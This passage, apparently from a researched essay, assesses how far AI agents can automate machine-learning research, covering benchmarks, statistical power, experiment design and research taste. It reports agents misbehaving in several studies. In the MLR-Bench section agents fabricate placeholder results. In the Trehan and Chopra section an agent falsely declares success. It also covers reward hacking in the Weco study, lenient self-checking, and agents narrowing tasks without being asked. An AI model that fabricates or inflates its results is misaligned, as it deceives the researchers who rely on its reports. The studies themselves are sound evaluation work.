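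Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, released in September 2026, measures the problem directly. Agents work for 24 hours on each of 29 machine learning tasks. After every submission, they see their score on a validation set, while the benchmark records their score on a hidden test set. The gap is the difference between the two scores divided by the larger one, and it measures how much of the apparent progress fails to carry over. For example, an agent that averages 0.60 on validation and 0.45 on the hidden test has a gap of 25%. Bespoke Labs cautions that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, since the hidden data may be harder.

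In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 tried to speed up a language model on ordinary processors. The chart shows the best visible score so far, so that score could not fall, but the hidden score of the selected version dropped at one point. An engineer watching only the visible score would have missed the drop.

To compare agents, Bespoke Labs averages the hidden score over the whole run, so early improvements count for more. An agent that holds a score of 0.2 for six hours and 0.5 for the remaining 18 averages 0.425. If it makes the same improvement at hour 18, it averages 0.275. GPT-6 Astra often started with a strong solution and led for about the first three hours before Fable 5.1 overtook it. A two-hour test would have ranked GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1.

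The agents also differed in how often they only adjusted the settings of an existing method. In a sample of 200 rounds per model, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 55.5% of rounds, GPT-6 Astra in 27.5%, and Fable 5.1 in 7.0%. Across models, submitting more often was not associated with better hidden scores. Persistence helps less than the description of the loop suggests, and the quality of the proposals still matters.

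### Mathematics

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence of what agents can do with a checker, because a proof covers every case to which the theorem applies. An agent can do well on 200 test questions by luck, but a proof with a gap fails. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem means that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about data can't, on most random inputs, use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The proof has a Lean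 certificate. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

This was harder than improving a score. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is correct, but not that it helps complete the proof. The system had to find a promising route with much less guidance than an agent that gets a score after every experiment.

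Originality therefore doesn't separate a research intern from an autonomous researcher. Agents have proved a conjecture that experts had failed to prove, and found an alignment method that their human overseers would not have expected to work. In both cases, people had already chosen the problem and decided what would count as solving it. For the conjecture, people had also stated the exact claim, and other researchers already knew why it mattered.

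### Is AI progress itself checkable?

If much of the progress at leading AI companies consists of improving measurable results, such as kernel speed, training time and benchmark scores, agents might take over most of that work without learning to choose a research question. A company could divide its research into tasks that can be scored automatically and give each one to a team of agents.

The best evidence for this view comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Weco AI, which builds research agents. One agent proposed changes to the code of another agent's scaffold, and the system kept a change only if the new version did better on data that the agent under revision never saw. Over eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers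 had developed over two years.

The gains carried over to tasks outside the loop. On four other benchmarks, including one about weather forecasting, the final version matched or beat the engineers' agent. Reward hacking also fell, although nobody had selected for this. Its rate on a separate set of kernel tasks dropped from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Hidden scores may have helped, because tricks that raised only the visible scores gave a version no advantage in selection.

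Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent was also better at improving agents, as it would need to be for progress to accelerate. They compared a version from halfway through the run with the engineers' agent at this task, running each three times. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. The experiment also changed only the scaffold and kept the underlying models the same.

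Training time is an obstacle to extending this to whole models. On FML-bench, each experiment takes at most 40 minutes, so an agent can finish 100 of them in a few days. If each attempt were a month-long training run, 100 attempts in sequence would take more than eight years. Companies therefore have to experiment on small models and judge which findings will hold on large ones. The half-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4.0 shows that a large effect on small models can disappear on a large one.

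A company also wants many things from a model, some of which have no good score. Wen and colleagues note that even a task with a clear score becomes less clear-cut in production, where a new method must also run efficiently on the company's hardware and fit its existing systems. They expect the bottleneck in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can't exploit.

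So the argument is probably right about a large and growing share of the engineering, but it depends on someone choosing good measures and noticing when they stop being good. There is some evidence that agents can notice this themselves. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* describes a training loop that pushed its internal score to record highs while the external result that score was meant to predict didn't change. The system then began looking for changes that improved the external result, even if they lowered the internal score. The paper acknowledges that this happened on one benchmark with one base model. The external result came from a public leaderboard, so the system still had a score that someone else had chosen.

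## Designing an experiment and interpreting its results

Once somebody has chosen a score, an agent can work for days without help to raise it. A company that asks what is holding back its model's arithmetic doesn't yet have a score to raise, so the researcher has to design an experiment that could answer the question and then decide what the result means. Agents do this less reliably than they run experiments. Their errors are also easier to miss, because a badly designed experiment still produces results that look orderly.

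### Turning a question into a test

The company's question is too broad to test directly, so the researcher first has to pick one possible cause and state a claim about it that could turn out to be false. If the researcher picks the data filter, the claim might be that the model will do better on a fixed set of arithmetic problems when the filter stops discarding pages full of numbers and everything else stays the same.

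The researcher can also keep the total amount of text constant by removing as much other text as the restored number pages add. The models trained with the old filter are then the baseline, and the models trained with the number pages restored are the treatment.

A third group would make the experiment much more informative. It gets back the same quantity of discarded pages, but chosen at random. This control lets the researcher rule out the rival explanation that the filter is too strict about everything and numbers have nothing to do with it.

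A researcher looking only at the scores would have no reason to add that group. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the right controls depend on what causes what in the experiment and can't be determined from the statistical form of the data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that try to automate science, treats this as a neglected weakness. Models given only a topic and a question propose hypotheses that diverge from what the research eventually found, and they get closer only as they receive more detail about the experiment. An agent often can't identify which experiment would distinguish its hypothesis from rival ones until someone has given it much of the design.

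### How many runs are enough

Training involves chance, so two runs with the same filter end in slightly different scores. Let's say restoring the number pages really adds one point, and repeated runs with the same filter have a standard deviation of one point, so about two thirds of them land within a point of their average. If the researcher trains one model with each filter, the better filter will score lower about one time in four.

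Averaging several runs reduces the noise. With n runs per filter, the typical error in the gap between the two averages is:

**standard error = 1 point × √(2 ÷ n)**

By the usual convention, a gap counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Luck alone produces a gap that large one time in twenty. The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. A normal approximation gives these values:

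| Runs per filter | Gap needed for significance | Chance of detecting the one-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.60 points | 23% |
| 5 | 1.24 points | 35% |
| 10 | 0.88 points | 61% |
| 16 | 0.69 points | 81% |

With three runs per filter, the gap needed for significance is larger than the true gain, so the experiment can reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect. Significant results will average about 2.1 points, twice the true gain. The researcher will find no significant difference 77% of the time.

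That null result is only weak evidence against a real gain. It would occur 77% of the time if the gain were real and 95% of the time if there were none, so a researcher who started out thinking the gain was as likely as not should lower its probability only from 50% to about 45%. A null result from 16 runs per filter would lower it to about 17%.

The better experiment takes 32 training runs instead of six, and detecting a half-point gain would take about four times that many. Three runs per filter would be plenty to detect an effect as large as the 12-point drop in the debugging example. So the researcher has to decide how small a gain is worth the runs needed to detect it. An intern can calculate the number of runs once it has that threshold, but the threshold depends on what the company would do with the result.

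Researchers can reduce some of the noise with fewer resources. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which recommends calculating statistical power before running anything, cites an example in which collecting more responses to each test question cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. The extra responses make each model's measurement more precise, but they can't remove the differences between training runs.

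People also do too few repeat runs. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, has no error bars on its main results because each agent made only one run per task. *Autonomous Research Agents* finds that single runs, missing estimates of variation and underpowered experiments are widespread in studies that agents produce. Agents also ran underpowered experiments in shadow evaluations, where an agent works on an unpublished paper's research question and the paper's authors grade the result.

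### Saying in advance what each result would mean

Before the runs start, the researcher can write down how to read each outcome:

- If only the number pages help, the filter is discarding something that arithmetic needs.
- If the random pages help just as much, the filter is too strict in general.
- If neither helps after 16 runs per filter, a one-point gain is unlikely, and the next suspect deserves the computing time.

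Preregistration means formally recording the plan for an experiment before running it. Without it, a researcher can keep varying the experiment until something looks like a finding. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that the choices multiply in experiments on language models. Twelve wordings of the prompt, three families of models and four settings for randomness make 144 versions of one experiment. Even if there is no real effect, about seven will pass the 5% significance test by chance. Agents make this problem worse because they can try so many versions.

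### Agents that build their own tests

The benchmarks for improving a score all give the agent a measure that people designed. In *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), the agent has to design the measure itself. A company that changes its model every day needs to know quickly whether each change helped, but the most informative benchmarks are slow and expensive to run. The agent therefore has to build a cheap substitute that scores and ranks models as 14 established benchmarks do, covering coding, reasoning and professional work such as writing reports.

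The agent has three hours, $100 for its own thinking and another $100 for trial runs. It can try its questions on four models and see those models' scores on six of the 14 established benchmarks. It selects or writes at least 100 questions, programs to grade them and weights for combining the grades. It can revise the test as often as the budget allows, but must then freeze it. Zhang and colleagues then run the frozen test on 13 models, including nine the agent could not try, and compare the scores with those from all 14 benchmarks.

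There are two measures of success. Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that the agent's test puts in the same order as an established benchmark, so guessing gives 50%. Concordance also requires the scores themselves to match. If three models score 30%, 40% and 50% on the established benchmark and 60%, 70% and 80% on the agent's test, the pairwise agreement is perfect but the concordance is only 13 out of 100.

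Nine agents each built one test. The best, by Grok 4.7, reached about 75% pairwise agreement. The maximum possible is 91%, because the established benchmarks don't always agree with one another. GPT-6 Astra had the highest concordance, at just under 23.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues drew 120 questions at random from public sources, after people had chosen the sources and how many questions to take from each. This sample reached 68%. When they compared all the tests on the same models, only four of the agents' nine tests ordered the models better than the random sample did. Four did worse, and the ninth was so expensive to run that it used up its budget partway through. Each agent made only one attempt, so the ranking of the agents is shaky, but it is still notable that half of the finished tests did no better than the random sample.

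Grok collected good evidence but combined it badly. It searched for weights that reproduced the results it had been shown, and gave six of its 20 professional-work questions 94% of the weight. When Zhang and colleagues weighted all the questions equally, the test's concordance rose from 22 to 37, with almost no change in how well it ordered the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to choose questions that a program could grade easily. One asked for a letter count but supplied the answer, so it tested little beyond following instructions.

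GPT-6 Astra did better at interpreting a surprising result. In a trial run, a model lost a point on a memo for leaving out a statistic. Astra checked the question, found no request for that statistic, and corrected the question instead of concluding that the model was weak.

### Four attempts at a whole paper

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, tried to turn four AI research ideas into finished papers with as little human help as possible. They used six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation, and Claude Code for experiments and writing. Three attempts failed while the agents were running or evaluating the experiments. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

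The successful paper tested whether one could detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by measuring how much the model's repeated answers differ in meaning. It reported a negative result, but the failure was informative. People had still selected the idea and toned down the claims, and a person had to point out that some of the experiment's output was degenerate.

Trehan and Chopra describe six kinds of failure:

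- **Falling back on training data.** The agents used outdated software libraries and standard data formats even when their instructions said otherwise.
- **Implementation drift.** When one training run proved too slow, the agent replaced the planning method it was supposed to test with a simpler, more familiar one.
- **Losing track.** Over long sessions, agents forgot earlier settings and decisions, so conditions became inconsistent between experiments.
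- **Declaring success despite failure.** An agent announced that its hypothesis was validated although the reward signal in the experiment was a dummy, which left nothing to measure.
- **Too little knowledge of the field.** One project went on to test its hypothesis when the baseline was performing 95% below its published level.
- **Weak experimental design.** One experiment had a single run and a hypothesis too simple to support any conclusion. Another planned to train on a fixed set of data, although the method it was testing has to gather new data as it learns.

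Declaring success is especially damaging because it hides the other five. Trehan and Chopra traced it partly to the evaluating agent's reliance on an overly optimistic summary written by the agent that had run the experiment. They recommend evaluating the raw logs instead. They also suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages positive interpretations, but they did not test this.

Four attempts are too few to show how common each failure is, and stronger models have since replaced the ones used in them. The list is more useful as a guide to what to look for in larger studies.

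### Language models as judges

Larger studies need a way to grade hundreds of papers that have no answer key. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses 201 research topics from workshops at leading machine learning conferences. For each topic, the agent proposes an idea, plans it in detail, runs experiments and writes a paper. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then score the paper from 1 to 10 for clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality. They follow written criteria and can inspect the agent's code, and the final score is the average of their two scores.

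Running the experiments was the weakest stage. When Claude Code carried out ten of the projects, eight reported results from synthetic or placeholder data. Typically, the code had failed and the agent had substituted plausible numbers, even when its instructions forbade making up results. The judges caught more of these cases than human reviewers did, because they also looked at the code, while the reviewers mostly read the papers.

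To check the model judges' scores, Chen and colleagues recruited ten experienced conference reviewers and assigned two to each paper. The gap between a model's score and a person's was not significantly larger than the gap between two people's scores. This null result is encouraging, but the study may have been too small to detect a model that judges somewhat worse than a person.

The average also hides a serious disagreement between the two judges. When Chen and colleagues compared their own agent with The AI Scientist v2, Gemini gave The AI Scientist v2 an overall score of 5.0 and their agent 2.2, while Claude gave them 3.5 and 5.7. The averages, 4.25 and 3.95, suggest that the two agents are about equally good, although each judge scored one much higher than the other.

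A judge's opinion of an idea may also be a poor predictor of whether it works. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), where agents try to solve problems from research competitions, language models' judgments of how innovative a method was did not match how well it performed.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Judging an answer is easier when an expert has already written down what a good one must contain. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions each follow-up would have to meet. In about half of the 15 resulting tasks, the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question. One task, for example, is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

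Nine agents each wrote one paper for each of the 15 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 papers against the scientists' conditions. No paper met all of them. 114 papers failed the integrity conditions, which require a paper to match the work behind it. GPT-6 Astra's own papers met the integrity conditions in 11 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's in six and Claude Opus 5.5's in four. None of the other six agents' papers did. Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work too leniently, seldom backtracked, and narrowed the task without being asked.

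The standard is strict because a single mismatch fails the whole paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the individual verdicts and found that the papers failed about 20% of the integrity conditions. Typically, a paper claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had made nine, or 400 passes through the data when the logs recorded 320. Signs of outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, were very rare.

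They also traced a sample of the numbers in the papers back to the agents' files. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were real values from the wrong place. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that such values made up about four in five of the unsupported numbers. In one case, an agent reported a standard deviation as the error itself. In another, an agent credited the new method with the baseline's result, a mistake that can reverse a conclusion.

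This looks like progress over the invented data in MLR-Bench, although the tests differ too much to be sure. The mistakes are also harder to catch. Checking only whether a reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files would have missed at least 87% of the unsupported values.

The pass rates also depend on which model is judging. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity, and it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. However, both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest. Nobody has established which judge's grades are closer to a human expert's.

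### What reduces the errors

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that links each number in a paper to a specific result by finding the value in the agent's files and checking whether its label matches the words around the number. It certified 85 of the numbers they had labeled by hand, and 78 of those were right. It certifies only about a third of the correct numbers, so a person has to check the rest. A language model with the same evidence recognized nearly all the correct numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. On the numbers set aside for comparing the methods, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were correct.

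Other safeguards work while the agent is still doing the research. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) had several agents debate each hypothesis before the experiment and the results afterwards, with one agent assigned to look for weaknesses. Average paper quality was 5.62 out of 10 with the debates and 4.25 without them. The system also keeps a register of every measured value and rejects papers whose main results include numbers that aren't in it. Without the register, acceptable papers rose from three in ten to five in ten, which would look like an improvement on a benchmark that counted only acceptable papers, but three of those five contained numbers that no experiment had produced.

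Human advice made the largest difference. With no help, two of eight valid papers were acceptable. With help at six points, including the choice of hypothesis, the experimental design and the draft, seven of eight were. When a person had to approve every stage, only five in ten were acceptable. The samples are small, but the timing and content of the advice seem to matter more than the amount.

The project compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will do on new data. Working alone, the system finished the experiment and wrote a paper in which all eight methods had exactly zero bias. The register accepted the zeros because the experiment had produced them. But eight identical results can't show which method is better, and they suggest that the experiment never made the methods behave differently. In the version with human help, a person asked the system to check whether the methods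 gave different results at all. The methods differed in a new experiment, so the paper could compare them.

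## Choosing which research directions to pursue

The company with the weak arithmetic model can't investigate every possible cause. If it uses 32 training runs on the data filter, it has 32 fewer for finding out whether the model needs more worked sums or is too small. Choosing which cause to investigate before any results are in takes research taste.

Researchers use the term in slightly different ways. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which describes a test of biological data analysis, uses it to mean the chains of judgment calls that shape an analysis, such as which questions the data can support and when to revise the plan. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

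Taste is easier to test when split into four abilities: thinking of possible causes for the bad arithmetic, ranking them, deciding how much computing time each deserves, and noticing which results are important. An agent can be good at one and poor at another. For example, it may list forty plausible causes in a minute but not know which to try first.

### Coming up with ideas

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with the work of human research communities in four areas, measuring how well the models' citations and ideas matched those of the communities. The models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. They chose the same tasks and general methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approach. In the arithmetic example, a model might propose studying the training text but not propose restoring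 the discarded number pages.

A low match could also be a sign of originality. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals and human papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests they were mostly weaker directions rather than opportunities people had missed. However, the reviewers could only estimate how likely a proposal was to succeed.

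Models may be better at designing a study than at finding a question worth studying. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Human and language-model graders then blindly compared each proposal with a condensed paper by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist. Almost all of the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models released in 2026 beat Snyder's papers on research design, while GPT-4 had done so only 9% of the time. The newer models mostly lost on the importance of the question. But the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were important, so it's unclear what a model would have to do to win on that criterion.

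### What happens when people carry out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people test research ideas by experiment. They took the ideas from an earlier study, in which experts had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, and randomly assigned them to 43 researchers. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts the other 19. All concerned language models, for example how to make them more accurate or less biased.

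The researchers spent about 100 hours each on their projects. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the finished work from 1 to 10:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
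| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which is good evidence that the AI advantage disappeared. The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure and finished slightly behind, but with 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

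On most measures, scores given before execution also correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards. For AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that experts found most exciting as proposals tended to get lower excitement scores once executed. Reviewers of the finished projects noticed weaknesses they had little chance of seeing in a proposal.

How the agent selected ideas may have contributed to the drop. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. Choosing the most appealing of thousands of ideas favors those that look better than they are, much as choosing the best of 100 models on one test favors the lucky ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so the drop may be smaller for current models, but the experts' difficulty in judging an untested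 idea doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

### Ranking ideas before the results are known

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can learn to make these judgments better than the experts. The model reads descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, and predicts which will do better on most of a set of benchmarks. The correct answers come from the results tables of published papers.

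Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It reached 77% accuracy on 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Twenty-five experts also judged 45 pairs of ideas, with five experts on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, while the trained system was right on 29. Using only the best expert on each topic gave 27 right answers, so the system led the strongest people by only two pairs. Still, the test was hard for the system, because an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the two ideas swapped places.

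The benchmark leaves out ideas that failed before anyone published them, which are the ones a company would most like to avoid. The system's accuracy fell to 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas from the execution study by Si and colleagues. That is still useful for deciding what to try first, but the sample is small.

The system did well only when it learned from outcomes alone. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before each prediction, accuracy stayed near 48%. They suspect the model's own explanations were too poor to learn from. A researcher using the successful version would therefore get a prediction without reasoning to support it.

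*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extended this approach by training small models on results from public leaderboards. These models matched or beat frontier models (the most capable general ones) at comparing ideas. The method has so far been limited to language processing, and by its own account the paper has too few experiments to show how much such models would help in real research.

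Leaderboards don't cover every kind of idea, so other researchers use citations to judge ideas. *TastyBench*, an early test from December 2025, ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge model trained on citation data. The judge improved with more data and larger models, and it also worked on later papers and on fields outside its training data. Its gains held when the compared papers had similar authors, institutions, dates and topics, so it wasn't just relying on famous names.

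The same project used the judge to train another model to propose ideas, and these were rated higher for potential impact than ideas from strong general models. The execution study is a reason to treat such ratings with caution, and a model that learns from citations may also learn what is fashionable.

Safety research often has no leaderboard and no quick result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore compares models with experienced safety researchers, who scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the high-confidence judgments. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

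The final test has 92 pairs of proposals with a large gap in score, on which estimated human agreement is 77%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, agreeing with the researchers on 60%, but the margin of error was about ten points, so its result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal addressed it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) summarizes research that found a related bias in peer review, where language models focus on technical validity and give novelty less weight than experts do.

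These scores measure agreement with the safety researchers, so a model with better judgment would lose points if those researchers share a mistaken belief about what works.

### Deciding what to spend experiments on

Sherburn's TasteVal tests how well a model uses limited computing time once it has a problem to work on. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of H100 computing time or 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best of their attempts is the standard for that task.

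The main measure is how much less computing time the model needs than the expert to reach the same score:

**compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time**

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it would need about 17 hours of computing time to get as far as the expert did in 40. The size of its lead over the expert is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from about 35 hours down to nine. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts.

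By this measure, leading models have doubled their taste about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that. Yet their final scores show no such acceleration. The discrepancy may arise because progress slows towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better model reaches the expert's score much earlier. The three-month figure is therefore a shaky basis for forecasts, some of which use taste as a multiplier on computing power.

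TasteVal is the strongest evidence that models can match experts at part of this work, but it starts from a fixed research problem. A model could choose excellent experiments on the data filter without evaluating whether arithmetic was worth fixing.

### Recognizing which finding matters

An agent may run a good set of experiments and then miss what is interesting about them. Epoch AI looked for this and other weaknesses by giving models work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

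*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) grades a model's work on each task against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The score is the share of requirements it meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. That doesn't mean they did 65% of the job, since they may have met mainly the easier requirements, and a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes.

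In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. This was the most striking number in the data, and Astra reported it as a key finding about what the models could do, without recognizing that its own error had caused it.

Newer models were still making related mistakes in November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

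On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This makes it risky to have an agent produce several reports and choose the best one, because the choice depends on the same weak judgment.

Hong and colleagues found in October that models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. This fits the weakness that Zhong and colleagues found in the models' concrete approaches. It is harder to reconcile with the political science results, where the models' designs were their strong point. But the graders there compared written plans, and a plan's problems may not show until someone tries to run it.

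### Is taste a separate skill?

Some researchers think taste is different in kind from programming or mathematics, because people acquire it from slow and scarce feedback. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, it took roughly 4,400 hours of work to find out how 43 ideas turned out, while a coding agent can learn in seconds whether its program passes a test. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

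Others think taste is mostly prediction, which models will learn as they have learned other kinds. Wen and colleagues argue that people develop research intuition through experience, and that a model can study far more papers and results than any person could. Their data offer some support, since training on past outcomes raised GPT-4.1's score by about 25 points but raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo's only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research.

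The two sides may be describing different decisions. For choosing between two methods with the same goal, old papers supply thousands of examples with known winners, and the evidence favors the prediction view. The only labels available for choosing between goals may be citations or expert opinions, and experts often disagree. If those labels don't reflect a reliable standard, a model can't learn one from them.

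Training on one set of opinions may not help with another, either. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its creators doubted that improving on one such benchmark would carry over to others whose answers are hard to verify, because models would already be much stronger if that were easy.

### Can many cheap experiments replace taste?

A company might not need good taste in research ideas if it can test all of them. The value of ranking ideas better depends on how many experiments it saves, which a simple model can roughly estimate.

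Suppose one idea in ten works. Testing ideas at random then takes ten experiments per success on average. Now let a ranker choose between two ideas before each experiment. If p is the share of ideas that work, and a is how often the ranker picks the working idea when only one of the two works, then the chosen idea works with probability:

**p² + 2p(1 − p) × a**

Suppose each idea has an independent 10% chance of working, and a ranker picks which idea in a pair to test. Both ideas work in 1% of pairs, so either choice succeeds. Only one works in 18% of pairs, and a ranker with 77% accuracy picks it 77% of the time. The probability of success is therefore 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.77, or about 0.149, so a success takes 6.7 experiments on average instead of ten.

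The ranker can save more by choosing from a larger group. In a knockout tournament of 16 ideas, the formula applies four times, with the result of each round as p in the next:

| Ranker's accuracy | Experiments per success, best of 2 | Experiments per success, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 77% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 5.3 | 1.2 |

Even a ranker that is right 60% of the time nearly halves the number of experiments, and one that is right 77% of the time cuts it by more than three quarters. The reduction is larger when good ideas are rare. If only one idea in 100 works, the 77% ranker reduces the average from 100 experiments to about 18.

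These figures are optimistic. They rest on the assumption that the ranker's errors are independent, but an idea that looks better than it is may win every round because the ranker repeats the same mistake. They also rest on the assumptions that generating ideas takes no resources and that accuracy at picking the better of two methods carries over to picking one that works.

How much a ranker helps depends on the compute and time each experiment takes. With 16 ideas to choose from, the 77% ranker saves 7.6 experiments per success. That is about four GPU hours if each experiment takes half an hour on one GPU, which is hardly worth building a ranker for. If each experiment is a month-long training run and the runs have to happen one after another, the ranker saves more than seven months.

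A better ranker also reduces the number of false successes. A company that picks ideas at random tests nine bad ones for every good one. If one bad idea in twenty passes its test by luck, the company gets nearly one false success for every two real ones. With the 77% ranker, it gets about one for every 15 real ones.

Where a reliable score exists, experiments that take little time and compute can replace a good deal of research taste. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the best example. In it, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in a language model, such as deception and flattery. Each training attempt took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the agents kept improving their methods against public safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who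 had up to eight hours each.

Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results. The loose directions people gave the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment did help, but perhaps mainly by making them try different things. When ideas are this easy to test, variety may help more than expert advice.

Finding a new kind of method is harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe early results from InnovationEval, in which agents try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had a clear score to improve and used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the published gains.

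This figure comes from a single technique and could be very different for another. But it shows a limit of the calculation, which assumes that some candidate ideas work. If none of them does, p is zero, and neither a perfect ranker nor a larger computing budget will produce a success.

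## Deciding when to stop, change course or start again

A researcher whose experiments keep failing has to decide whether to try again, try something else or give up. At the company with the weak arithmetic model, this can involve four separate decisions:

- **Whether the result is good enough.** Restoring the discarded number pages adds one point. The company could accept that or look for a larger gain.
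- **Whether the approach is dead.** Restoring the pages adds nothing. Either the filter does no harm, or the experiment was too small to detect it.
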